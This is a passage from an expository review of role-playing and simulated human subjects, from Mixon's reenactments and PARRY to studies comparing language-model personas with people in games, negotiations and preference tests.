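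Miller reviewed the evidence in 1972 and concluded that role-playing could not replace deception experiments. One difficulty is that researchers can only tell whether role-players got an effect right by also running the deception experiment. Companies that test simulated customers against paid role-players have the same problem, because the role-players may differ from real customers.

Mixon defended role-playing in *Instead of Deception* (1972). He thought Freedman's objection applied much less to people who act out a situation than to people who read about it and say what they would do. He staged Milgram's experiment with role-players and varied the script until everyone obeyed or nobody did. They obeyed when the script implied that the experimenter had things under control, and refused when it was clear that the victim was coming to harm. On this account, Milgram's subjects obeyed partly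 because they had reason to trust the experimenter, which a brief description of the experiment leaves out.

Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, found the arguments for replacing experiments with role-playing more controversial than the technique itself. He thought researchers could justify role-playing for particular problems, as they would any other method. That seems right, and Mixon's distinction suggests that acting out a scene should help most when a decision depends on how other people respond.

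### Acting out real conflicts

Forecasting research supports this. In a method called simulated interaction, participants read a short description of a conflict, each take the role of one party, and negotiate until they reach a decision. The researcher treats that decision as a forecast of what the real parties did.

Green (2005), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, compared role-playing with unaided judgement and game theory as ways to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. Students who read descriptions of the conflicts and used their own judgement picked the actual decision 32% of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, were right 31% of the time. When students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 62% of the time.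 Green had added three of the conflicts because they were of types that game theorists preferred, in case his earlier selection had put the theorists at a disadvantage.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary on Green's earlier study, estimated that role-playing reduced error by 44% compared with game theory. He argued that the true advantage was probably larger, because biases in the design favoured the game theorists. Armstrong had long advocated role-playing, but the later results also favour it.

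Acting helps partly because a role changes how people see the same facts. Armstrong cites a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people with identical data made substantially different forecasts depending on their assigned role. In a simulated interaction, people with different goals argue for each side and reply to each other, whereas someone judging a conflict alone has to imagine both sides' views and every reply.

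Armstrong also describes senior American officers who role-played a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, and that any bombing would be worse overall than none. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

Forecasters can also improve on unaided judgement without role-playing. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis, included a method called structured analogies, in which experts list similar past conflicts and use their outcomes to predict the new one. Their forecasts were right 45% of the time, well below the accuracy of simulated interaction.

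These results are the best evidence that role-playing can reproduce a decision, although the role-players were wrong 38% of the time. The decisions were made jointly, and a group can reach the right settlement even if nobody in it reasons like the person they are playing. The role-players were students with little experience of running a company or a union, so their accuracy probably came more from the structure of each conflict than from insight into the individuals.

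This pattern is the opposite of the one in REFLEX, where language models did better at judging the results of experiments than at acting them out. But REFLEX drew on classic studies whose results may have been in the models' training data, whereas Green's students were unlikely to know how the conflicts ended. Human role-players also bring ordinary human reactions to a negotiation without being told to, and it would be risky to assume that a model in character does the same.

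### When the money is imaginary

Green's students had no jobs or fortunes at stake, which matters a good deal for some decisions. Economists call the difference between what people choose when the consequences are imaginary and when they are real hypothetical bias. A 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they did pay. The median stated value was 1.35 times the actual one.

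Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, measured the difference for gambles. They gave people ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. Each lottery had a 10% chance of paying its higher prize in the first row, and the chance rose by ten points a row to 100%. Somebody who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery in the first four rows and the risky one from the fifth, where the risky lottery averages about $1.98 and the safe one $1.80. Each safe choice beyond the fourth indicates more aversion to risk.

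Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At each scale, the same people made the choices twice, first with imaginary money and then for cash.

| Scale of prizes | People | Safe choices, imaginary money | Safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People were about as cautious with hundreds of imaginary dollars as with a few real ones, but they became much more cautious as the real prizes grew. At the 20-times scale, 44 of the 93 people made more safe choices with real money than with imaginary money, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. At the largest scale, 6 of the 18 people chose the safe lottery until the risky one was certain to pay its top prize. In the ninth row, they therefore chose a lottery that paid about $176 on average over one that paid about $313, to avoid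 a 10% chance of getting only $9.

The imaginary choices would also have led an economist to the wrong theory. A common assumption is that the value people place on an amount of money $x$ is

$$u(x) = x^{1-r},$$

where $r$ measures aversion to risk and is less than 1. Multiplying every prize by $k$ multiplies every value by $k^{1-r}$, which leaves the ranking of the lotteries unchanged. People should therefore make the same number of safe choices at every scale. The imaginary choices fit that prediction quite well, but the real ones contradict it.

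In that experiment, people always worked through the list for small or imaginary prizes before they faced the large real ones, so practice might have explained the change. In a follow-up with the same main title, Holt and Laury gave each person only one version of the list. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, and from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money. People's imagined choices were therefore almost the same as real ones at the lower stakes, but showed less caution than real ones at the higher stakes.

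People also choose differently over losses when the money is imaginary. In another study by Laury and Holt, more than half of the people who avoided risk over imaginary gains sought it over imaginary losses. That reversal is central to prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. With cash, the reversal was much less common, and the most common pattern was to avoid risk over both gains and losses.

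Other researchers have found less of a gap. Jacobson and Petrie (2009) found the same attitudes to risk among Rwandan adults whether the payoffs were real or imaginary, and Bellemare and Shearer (2010) found no difference among Canadian tree-planters. Hypothetical bias therefore varies with the people and the task, which makes it hard to remove with a standard correction. A simulated parent deciding on a $1,000 package is in the position of Holt and Laury's subjects with imaginary money, and its training text is full of other people's statements about what they would buy. (Whether offering a model payment changes its choices is a separate question.)

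### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Researchers in the earlier examples could compare choices under known conditions. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, had a harder problem because he wanted to simulate an illness whose workings nobody could observe. His program PARRY, which he and his colleagues described in 1971, played a paranoid patient in an interview by teletype.

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY worked. The program compared each sentence from the interviewer with stored patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It also kept scores for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust, while friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then selected a prewritten reply based on these scores and the topic.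 In one interview, its replies included complaints about crooked gambling at a racetrack and a claim that gangsters had too much power.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Colby and Hilf also asked 100 computer scientists, who might be better at spotting a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied (48%) were right. Both groups' results were close to chance.

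The comparison was narrower than the number of judges suggests. According to *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter of Colby's book on PARRY, only three patients took part, and one of them gave six of the interviews. The judges also had to work from interviews that others had conducted. Colby and Hilf admitted that the program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves.

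Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, thought the whole method was mistaken. In a satirical letter to *Communications of the ACM* in 1974, he announced a program that simulated an autistic child by not responding at all. He reported that psychiatrists had recognized the condition and that the program would even run on a typewriter with no computer attached. He was mocking the idea that reproducing behavior explains it, since a typewriter can match a silent child's output perfectly without containing any theory of why the child is silent.

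Colby's own results support Weizenbaum on the transcript test. Colby and Hilf built a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said, and sent its transcripts to another 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) correctly identified the program. The random version had passed too, and Colby concluded that the test was weak. This may be because a judge who expects a disturbed patient can read a program's mistakes as symptoms. For example, when the ordinary PARRY gave an irrelevant answer about gangsters, one interviewing psychiatrist called it a non sequitur but wondered whether the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

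A more detailed test, reported in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973), did find differences. Psychiatrists rated individual replies on twelve characteristics, each from 0 to 9. PARRY scored higher than the patients for suspiciousness (4.33 against 2.87) but lower for delusions (1.51 against 3.06). For thought disorder, the ordinary PARRY scored 3.78 against the patients' 2.29, and the random version scored 5.94 against 2.99 for the patients in its comparison. The rules for choosing replies therefore made PARRY more like a patient, although judges asked to pick out the machine had not noticed this difference.

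In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974), Colby accepted the objection that a program can match a person's output without sharing the mechanism behind it, calling this "so true as to be an A-I truism". He argued that when scientists cannot observe a mechanism, they have to guess at one and treat the guess as an analogy. The analogy becomes more plausible as it survives tests and proves useful. He also defended PARRY as a practice patient for students, who could learn which remarks made it withhold information or end the interview.

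This is a reasonable defence of building such models, but it depends heavily on the choice of test. Colby had some evidence from changing the program's settings. One version of PARRY started with higher levels of fear, anger and mistrust, raised them faster and had delusions about the Mafia. Psychiatrists rated it more paranoid than the patients, and rated a milder version less so. This showed that the settings affected PARRY's behaviour as intended, but not that similar processes operate in patients.

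According to Colby's theory, paranoid thinking is a way of avoiding humiliation, so patients who became less sensitive to humiliation should become less paranoid. Colby suggested reducing this sensitivity as a treatment and left clinicians to find out whether it worked. A trial would have tested his explanation of the illness far better than another set of transcripts.

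## Games and negotiations compared with human play

Testing Colby's treatment would have meant changing something about real patients. Changing the conditions is much easier in an economic game, because the rules fix what each player knows, what the player can do and what every outcome pays. Thousands of people have played the best-known games for real money, so researchers can compare a model's choices with theirs. The drawback, as with REFLEX, is that the published results may be in a model's training data.

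### Undercutting by one

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the 11–20 money request game in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

A player who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, the largest guaranteed amount. With one step of reasoning, he expects the other to ask for 20, so he asks for 19 to get 39. With two steps, he expects the other to ask for 19, so he asks for 18 to get 38. A request of $20-k$ suggests $k$ steps, and economists call this level-k reasoning.

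The steps never settle on an answer. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the chain starts again. Game theory therefore predicts a mixture of requests. If a share $p_j$ of players ask for $j$, a request of $j$ below 20 earns on average

$$j + 20\,p_{j+1}.$$

In equilibrium, every amount that players request must earn them 20 on average, because asking for 20 guarantees that much. Asking for 19 earns an average of 20 only if 5% of players ask for 20. By the same reasoning, 10% must ask for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, and the remaining 25% ask for 15.

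The 108 people in the original experiment most often asked for 17, which suggests three steps of reasoning. But a single request of 17 is weak evidence of this, since some participants said they had just guessed. The distribution of requests and how it shifts when the rules change are more informative.

In early 2024, Gao, Burtch and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models for *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024). The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four of Llama. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20, two or three steps short of the usual human choice. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's. Every model's distribution differed from the human one by more than chance would explain.

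These models may have misunderstood the game rather than reasoned one step where people reason three. When asked to explain their requests, both Claude models sometimes reversed the rule, saying that asking for one shekel more than the other player would earn the bonus. GPT-3.5 described 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, although that is 20. Under a new rule, a request of 20 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People ask for 19 more often under this rule, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their requests, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12.

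Gao and colleagues tried most of the known ways to make a model's answers more human.

| Method | Effect on requests |
|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding encouragement | Little change in the largest models, and no closer to people in most cases |
| Assigning the role of a human or a rational player, or changing the language | Large shifts in some models, though the rules were the same |
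| Adding the demographic details of 143 Americans | No more variety and no closer fit |
| Showing three worked answers | Requests clustered around the examples |
| Supplying the original research paper | Closer to people, but still clearly different |
| Using Centaur, a Llama model trained on records of human experiments | Varied requests, but still unlike people's |
| Training GPT-4o on the published human answers | No detectable difference from people |

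The only success came from training a model on the answers it then had to reproduce, so the result is not evidence of how that model would play a different game.

All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably not misread the bonus rule. In August 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the game on twelve small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the Qwen3 family, the fit to human play improved steadily with model size. Matching the human distribution would require moving the requests of the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, by an average of 5.7 shekels, compared with about 0.6 for the largest, with 32 billion.

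That close fit depended on the wording. When Bin Tareaf changed what the players were told about their personality or how to think, how often the larger model requested 17 varied by 44 percentage points, although each version was run only twice. All twelve models were small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would play.

### Telling the model how people reason

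Gao and colleagues mostly asked one kind of character to produce the whole range of human play. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used a mixture instead. They wrote instructions for several characters who reason to different depths, and had GPT-4o play each of them. If $\hat P_\theta$ is the distribution of requests under instruction $\theta$ and $P$ is the human distribution, they chose the weights $w_\theta$ that solve

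$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\ \sum_\theta w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big), \qquad w_\theta \ge 0,\quad \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1,$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. They fitted the weights to the original 11–20 game and then kept them fixed while they changed the game.

Many mixtures of characters can fit human play in a single game. Manning and Horton also tried historical figures, Myers–Briggs personality types and characters told to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people in one version of the game and failed in others. A character told to ask for 17, for example, can't follow that instruction in a game that runs from 1 to 10, but one told to think two steps ahead can play either version.

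For a larger test, they defined 883,320 new games by varying the range, the bonus and how the money is shared out. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without special instructions. It also outperformed two established theories, game-theoretic equilibrium by a factor of 1.38 and a mathematical model of limited reasoning by a factor of 1.48.

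This is good evidence that a simulation can stay accurate when the payoffs change, which was Lucas's concern. But the researchers supplied the limits on reasoning and used human data to set how common each one was. The model worked out what a person with a given limit would do in an unfamiliar game. That is useful for prediction, though it doesn't show that a model asked to play an ordinary person would adopt those limits without being told to.

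Later work narrows down what a persona prompt needs to contain. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from past players' records and used them to simulate different people in games with new rules. On their scale, 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is a match as close as a second sample of people would give. In 884 new versions of the 11–20 game, a model with no profile scored 12.2. Adding one feature, how closely a past player's request had followed the incentives, raised the score to 73.5. A profile with all seven features scored 70.8, so the extra detail didn't help.

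The same happened in a public goods game, where players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The score rose from −1.0 to 65.5 when the profile included how sharply a past player had cut contributions after others behaved badly. Three general-purpose persona libraries scored between −8.7 and 18.6. One relevant fact about how someone reacts seems to help much more than a general description of them.

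Na and colleagues pooled all the games that shared a bonus rule, so a simulation could score well by matching the overall frequency of each request, even if it predicted the requests under the wrong payoffs. Profiles from one kind of game varied in how well they worked for another, and some made the simulation worse than it was with no profile.

### Cooperation on a network

A repeated game is a better test of the decision process than the 11–20 game, which ends after one choice, because each player also reacts to what others have done. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the people.

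The experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 7 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. Each player made one choice per round, which applied to all their neighbours on a network. A player with four neighbours, two of whom cooperated, would earn 14 points by cooperating and 20 by defecting. The prompts called the choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognize the game.

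One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round, so players couldn't build relationships.

The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice: Llama 4, Qwen3, SmolLM2, two sizes of DeepSeek, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and two Llama 3.1 models with altered safety training. Cooperation varied widely among them. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. The finer comparisons are therefore more informative than its match on average cooperation, which is partly a result of this selection.

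Cooperation among the Llama 4 players fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. It was also about the same on both networks, matching a human result that was surprising because theory predicted more cooperation on an uneven network. The human and simulated curves typically differed by about 10 percentage points, and their correlation was about 0.6. The simulation followed the broad trend better than the round-to-round changes.

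The individual players were less realistic. The researchers calculated the share of rounds in which each player cooperated, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of those shares.

| Network | Mean, people | Mean, Llama 4 | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
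| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

On the lattice, people within one standard deviation of the mean cooperated in 20% to 54% of rounds, while the same range for simulated players was only 22% to 36%. The human group included some very generous and some very selfish players, and the simulated group had few of either. On the uneven network, the simulated spread was much closer to the human one. But even there, a population of identical players who cooperated at random, all at the average human rate, matched the human distribution more closely than Llama 4 did.

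Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then looked at conditional cooperation, the chance that a player cooperates given how many neighbours just did. In people, this chance rises roughly in a straight line, with separate lines for players who have just cooperated and those who have just defected. The simulated players' responses were often steeper and didn't follow a straight line. After Llama 4 players on the lattice cooperated, their chance of cooperating again was typically about 40 percentage points off the human figure. After they defected, they, unlike people, became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated.

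Suppose a town wants more residents to recycle and pays a few on each street to start. If residents react like the people on the lattice, some of the paid recyclers' neighbours should start too. A simulation with the Llama 4 rule could reproduce the town's average recycling rate quite well and still predict that non-recyclers would become even less likely to start.

The original experimenters suspected that some of their participants were choosing at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the simulated players with random ones. On the lattice, this raised the correlation between human and simulated changes from round to round from 0.28 to 0.47, and cut the typical error in conditional cooperation after cooperating from about 40 points to 26. But it did not correct the reversed response after defecting, and on the uneven network it made the spread between individuals slightly less realistic.

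In a smaller experiment, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five older open models with people who played 100 rounds against either one partner or a changing series of partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, presumably because a stranger is unlikely to reciprocate. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time in both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Llama 3.1 ended near the human rate with a fixed partner. Each model played only one series of 100 rounds per condition, so the exact figures matter less than the models' general failure to cooperate much less with changing partners.

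Bin Tareaf found a similar problem in a public goods game with ten rounds. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed amounts close enough to the human average to count as equivalent. By the last round none did, because people contribute less as the game goes on, and most of the models contributed more. A simple program that contributes if others do reduced its contribution from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people do. Models seem better at making a plausible first move than at reacting to what follows.

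### Effects without the variety

Laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, supply and queues, show the same split between averages and individuals. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave eleven models the instructions from nine such experiments and compared the answers with data from a recent project that had repeated the experiments on people at several sites. The models, which included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5, did not have the training in long reasoning that later became common.

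The researchers counted an effect as reproduced if it went in the human direction and was statistically significant at the 1% level. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine experiments and the smallest only three, but the distributions of answers matched the human ones much less well. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, one of the better models, the difference in spread between its answers and people's accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four experiments. For example, people deciding how much of a profitable product to stock ordered a wide range of quantities, while four of the strongest models settled on a few values.

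The difference in spread would matter to a company designing a warehouse. If every shop orders 100 units a week, the warehouse needs little spare stock. If half the shops order 50 and half order 150, the average is the same, but a change in which shops order can leave the warehouse short. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before it answered shifted the average order more than the spread, and improved the fit to human play in some experiments but worsened it in others.

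The hardest experiment involved queues. Customers decided in turn whether to buy a product that might be worthless, and each purchase lengthened the wait for the next customer. In one condition nobody knew the product's quality, and in the other each customer had a 50% chance of knowing it. In the second condition, the length of the wait is a signal of quality, and people respond to both short and long waits. A short wait suggests that informed customers have turned the product down, like an empty restaurant at dinner time, and a long wait suggests that they have bought it.

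No model reproduced both responses, which were to buy less often after a short wait and more often after a long one when some customers might be informed. GPT-4's uninformed customers always bought after a one-week wait when nobody was informed, but only 11.7% of the time when some might be. However, they treated longer waits only as a drawback. A short wait didn't put off DeepSeek's uninformed customers, but at three weeks the share who bought rose from 0.7% to 89.1% when some customers might be informed. In the smallest Llama model, even the informed customers made the right choice only 39% of the time, so the others could learn little from the queue. A failure in one role can therefore spoil a simulation even if the other characters behave sensibly.

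### Negotiations that end the same way

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes a solver, which finds the best move, from a sampler, which produces the range of things people might plausibly do, including conceding late and accepting a poor deal. Developers train models mainly to be good solvers, but simulating people requires a sampler.

Andric tested four models, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in negotiations over a new regulation. A public authority and four interested parties had up to 15 turns to settle several issues, and the authority would decide any left unsettled. In one scenario, banks, their trade association and a public interest group discussed limits on the banks' own trading. In another, the parties had to agree on who would lose power first in an electricity shortage. On each turn, one character saw its private goals and the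 last five turns, then chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counteroffer or leave, and gave a short reason.

A fixed program classified the endings. To count as an agreement, a negotiation had to close with nearly everyone in support or with at least two parties making sustained concessions. Of 315 negotiations in which the characters kept no structured notes, 314 ended without one. Three of the models could reason privately before they answered, and switching this on produced no agreements in 135 runs. (SimBench, a benchmark of human survey and experimental data, also found that extra computation didn't bring models closer to people.)

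The reasoning made some transcripts look better. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's characters took a different path in each of 15 runs and softened their positions in 14. Someone who checked only for varied, lifelike bargaining would have approved this simulation, even though every run ended without agreement. GPT-5.2's characters were easier to fault because, with reasoning on, they made only counteroffers in all 45 runs.

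Agreement became common (141 of 180 negotiations) when each character updated a short private notebook before every move. The character recorded its own and the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of its opponents and the open issues. Andric ran further tests, mostly on Gemini, to find out why this helped. Characters did not reach agreement when given more room to write, notebooks on other subjects, free private thinking, or a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained. They apparently had to write down the state of the negotiation themselves, though it isn't clear from the tests why that works.

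Andric wrote simple programs to play the bank scenario under the same rules, to test whether holding out was the sensible strategy given that the authority would settle everything anyway without penalty. Programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, and ones that settled for a good enough deal did so in 7, so the rules allowed agreement. Programs that never conceded, or that waited for somebody else to concede first, never reached agreement, and the models behaved like these.

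No people played the game, so these results don't show how often people would have agreed. Andric argues that outcomes vary in every documented kind of bargaining among several parties. When American agencies negotiate rules with the affected parties, for instance, they reach full consensus about a third of the time. At that rate, 15 failures in a row would happen about once in 440 attempts. People might well fail to agree more often in Andric's game, but even if they failed 95% of the time, the chance of 135 failures in a row would be about one in a thousand.

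A simulation in which nobody ever agrees is probably wrong, but the right amount of agreement is unknown. With notebooks, Gemini's characters reached a compromise in 42 of 45 runs, which Andric also considers implausible. A researcher can't tell whether the characters behave more like people with or without notebooks. The hand-coded programs don't settle the question, because they follow textbook bargaining rules rather than human behavior.

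### Whether models are too rational

A common explanation for these differences is that models are more rational than people, or that they overestimate how rational people are. Andric cites a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues that found this overestimation in language models.

Overestimating how rational other people are can cost a player money. Suppose a large group of people each guess a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone is perfectly rational and expects the same of the others, everyone guesses 0. But if most people expect random guesses averaging 50, they guess about 33, and the winning number is about 22. A player who assumes the others reason perfectly guesses 0 and loses. A simulated public made up of such players would also be misleading, because they would follow the reasoning to its end, while most people stop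 early.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, turns the idea into a general proposal. Let $y_{\text{strategic}}$ be the choice that a standard theory of rational play recommends, and let $\delta$ be the systematic way in which people depart from it. Then

$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{LLM}} = y_{\text{strategic}}.$$

Teo attributes $\delta$ to bounded rationality, because people who can't work out the full solution rely on shortcuts. A model trained on textbook solutions to famous games can reproduce them without the same difficulty. In an unfamiliar game it would make errors, but not the ones people make. On this account, researchers could use a model's play as a rational baseline and add a correction for human behaviour. Teo expects the correction to be at least half a standard deviation larger against a named opponent than against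 an anonymous crowd.

This is a theory without new data, and some of the evidence Teo reviews supports it. In guessing games like the one above, models' choices are closer to the rational answer than people's are. One bargaining study found that models with better reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution and away from human results.

But other results in the same review point the other way. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the rational choice is to defect, so the baseline for cooperation is 0%. People cooperated 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 65%. The model was further from the baseline than people were, and adding the human correction of 37 points to its play would give a cooperation rate of 102%. Teo allows researchers to use another theory as the baseline where the usual one is implausible. That could make the formula work in a case like this, but it also makes the proposal harder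 to refute.

The forecasting experiment in Zhang and colleagues also fits the proposal poorly. People predicted the next day's demand and then saw how far off they were. In a stable market the error is mostly noise, and the rational response is to ignore it. In an unstable market it mostly reflects a lasting change, and a rational forecaster should adjust by 94% of the error. People adjusted by 59% in the stable market and 89% in the unstable one, and GPT-4 by 16% and 33%. GPT-4 changed its forecasts less than people did in both markets, which made it more rational than people in the stable market and much less rational in the unstable one.

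A further difficulty with the claim that models retrieve the rational solution is that textbooks and papers report how people play as well as how they should play. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The standard solution is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf changed the rule so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, which made it better to reject any lower offer.

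Of the twelve models, only one, a small model trained to reason, moved its threshold to 40. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its threshold was close to the usual human one, which no longer made sense in this game. Three other models had no clear threshold under the new rule, and one of them accepted 10 points when it could have had 40.

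A single correction toward human play can't work for models that err in such different ways. Researchers could estimate a separate correction for each model and game, but they would need human data from that game or a similar one, and they often use simulations because such data is scarce.

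## Whether a character's preferences stay stable

A correction researchers develop on one task works on another only if the character has the same preferences in both. People's preferences are usually stable enough for this.

If a character's preferences are stable, its stated priorities should predict its choices. It should also make the same trade-offs in different tasks, so a character who gives up $10 to save a stranger $20 in one game should accept the same deal in another. Its answers about what things are worth should fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the character always prefers the outcome with the higher number. A character could keep its voice and persona throughout a long conversation and still fail all of these tests.

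### Three answers about two hotel rooms

Suppose a character says it would pay at most $200 a night for a plain hotel room and at most $260 for one with a sea view. Both rooms cost $150. Someone then asks how much the price of the sea-view room could rise before the character would be equally happy with either room. The character says $20, but its first two answers imply $60. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but no pair of values for the two rooms fits all three.

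If the hotel raises the sea-view price to $190, the first two answers imply that the character gains $70 from that room and $50 from the plain one, so it should choose the sea-view room. But the third answer implies that $40 extra is too much. A hotel that used this character to set its prices would get different advice depending on which question it asked.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six models, using flights, apartments and hotels. They gave each model a short description of a person, such as someone whose main priority is a low fare, and asked it to answer on that person's behalf. If $U(x)$ is the dollar value of item $x$ and $p$ is its price, buying it brings a gain of $U(x) - p$. When the choice is between $x$ at price $p$ and $y$ at price $q$, the answer to the direct question should be

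$$[U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

For the hotel rooms, that is (260 − 150) − (200 − 150) = 60.

The researchers asked every question 15 times and averaged the replies, which cancelled out most of the randomness. They then looked for the set of item values that best fitted these averages. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the best-fitting values missed the averages by more than chance would explain in all nine combinations of product and person. For Qwen 3.6, this happened in four of the nine.

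The typical error after the best fit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel test was odd, though, because it offered half-star, 2.8-star and five-star rooms at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, and few people ever consider paying $1,000 for a half-star room. The hotel fit also had less freedom, since it had three room values to account for 23 answers, while the flight fit had 19 values for 38 answers.

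When Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question directly, the answers disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The disagreement reversed the preferred option once for GPT-5.5 and six times for Claude Opus 4.8. Splitting a comparison into small steps also produced inconsistent answers. The extra rent someone would pay for a large flat over a small one should equal the sum of what they'd pay for each small increase in size. In four tests of this kind, the two amounts differed for GPT-5.5 by an average of 5.8% of the price with two steps and 11.6% with sixteen. For GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, the difference rose from 8.3% to 36.2%.

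The formula could cause some of the poor fit, because it assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at any price. A tenant with $1,500 a month to spend can't pay $2,000 for a larger flat, however much she wants it. But a tight budget wouldn't easily explain the errors on cheap flights. A company that sets prices from a model's answers would have to deal with the errors whatever their cause.

### Trusting a stranger with ten dollars

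In the Trust Game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount triples on the way, and the stranger decides how much to return. A player who sends $6 and gets back half of the $18 ends with $13. If the stranger keeps everything, the player ends with $4. Economists use the amount sent as a measure of trust.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's beliefs about who trusts strangers predicted what its characters would send. The researchers used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of Gemma 2, all now old. They took 50 characters from an existing collection of personas with facts such as age, education and politics, and added random scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

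They elicited the models' beliefs in three ways. In the simplest, the model ranked groups, such as four age bands, by how trusting they are, with no description of the game. In the second, it read the rules before ranking the groups. In the third, it estimated how many dollars each group would send on average and how much the amounts would vary within the group.

The researchers then compared these beliefs with what the characters sent. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the order was right. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To measure whether the size of the differences was right, they used eta-squared, the share of the variation in amounts that lies between groups:

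$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between group averages}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

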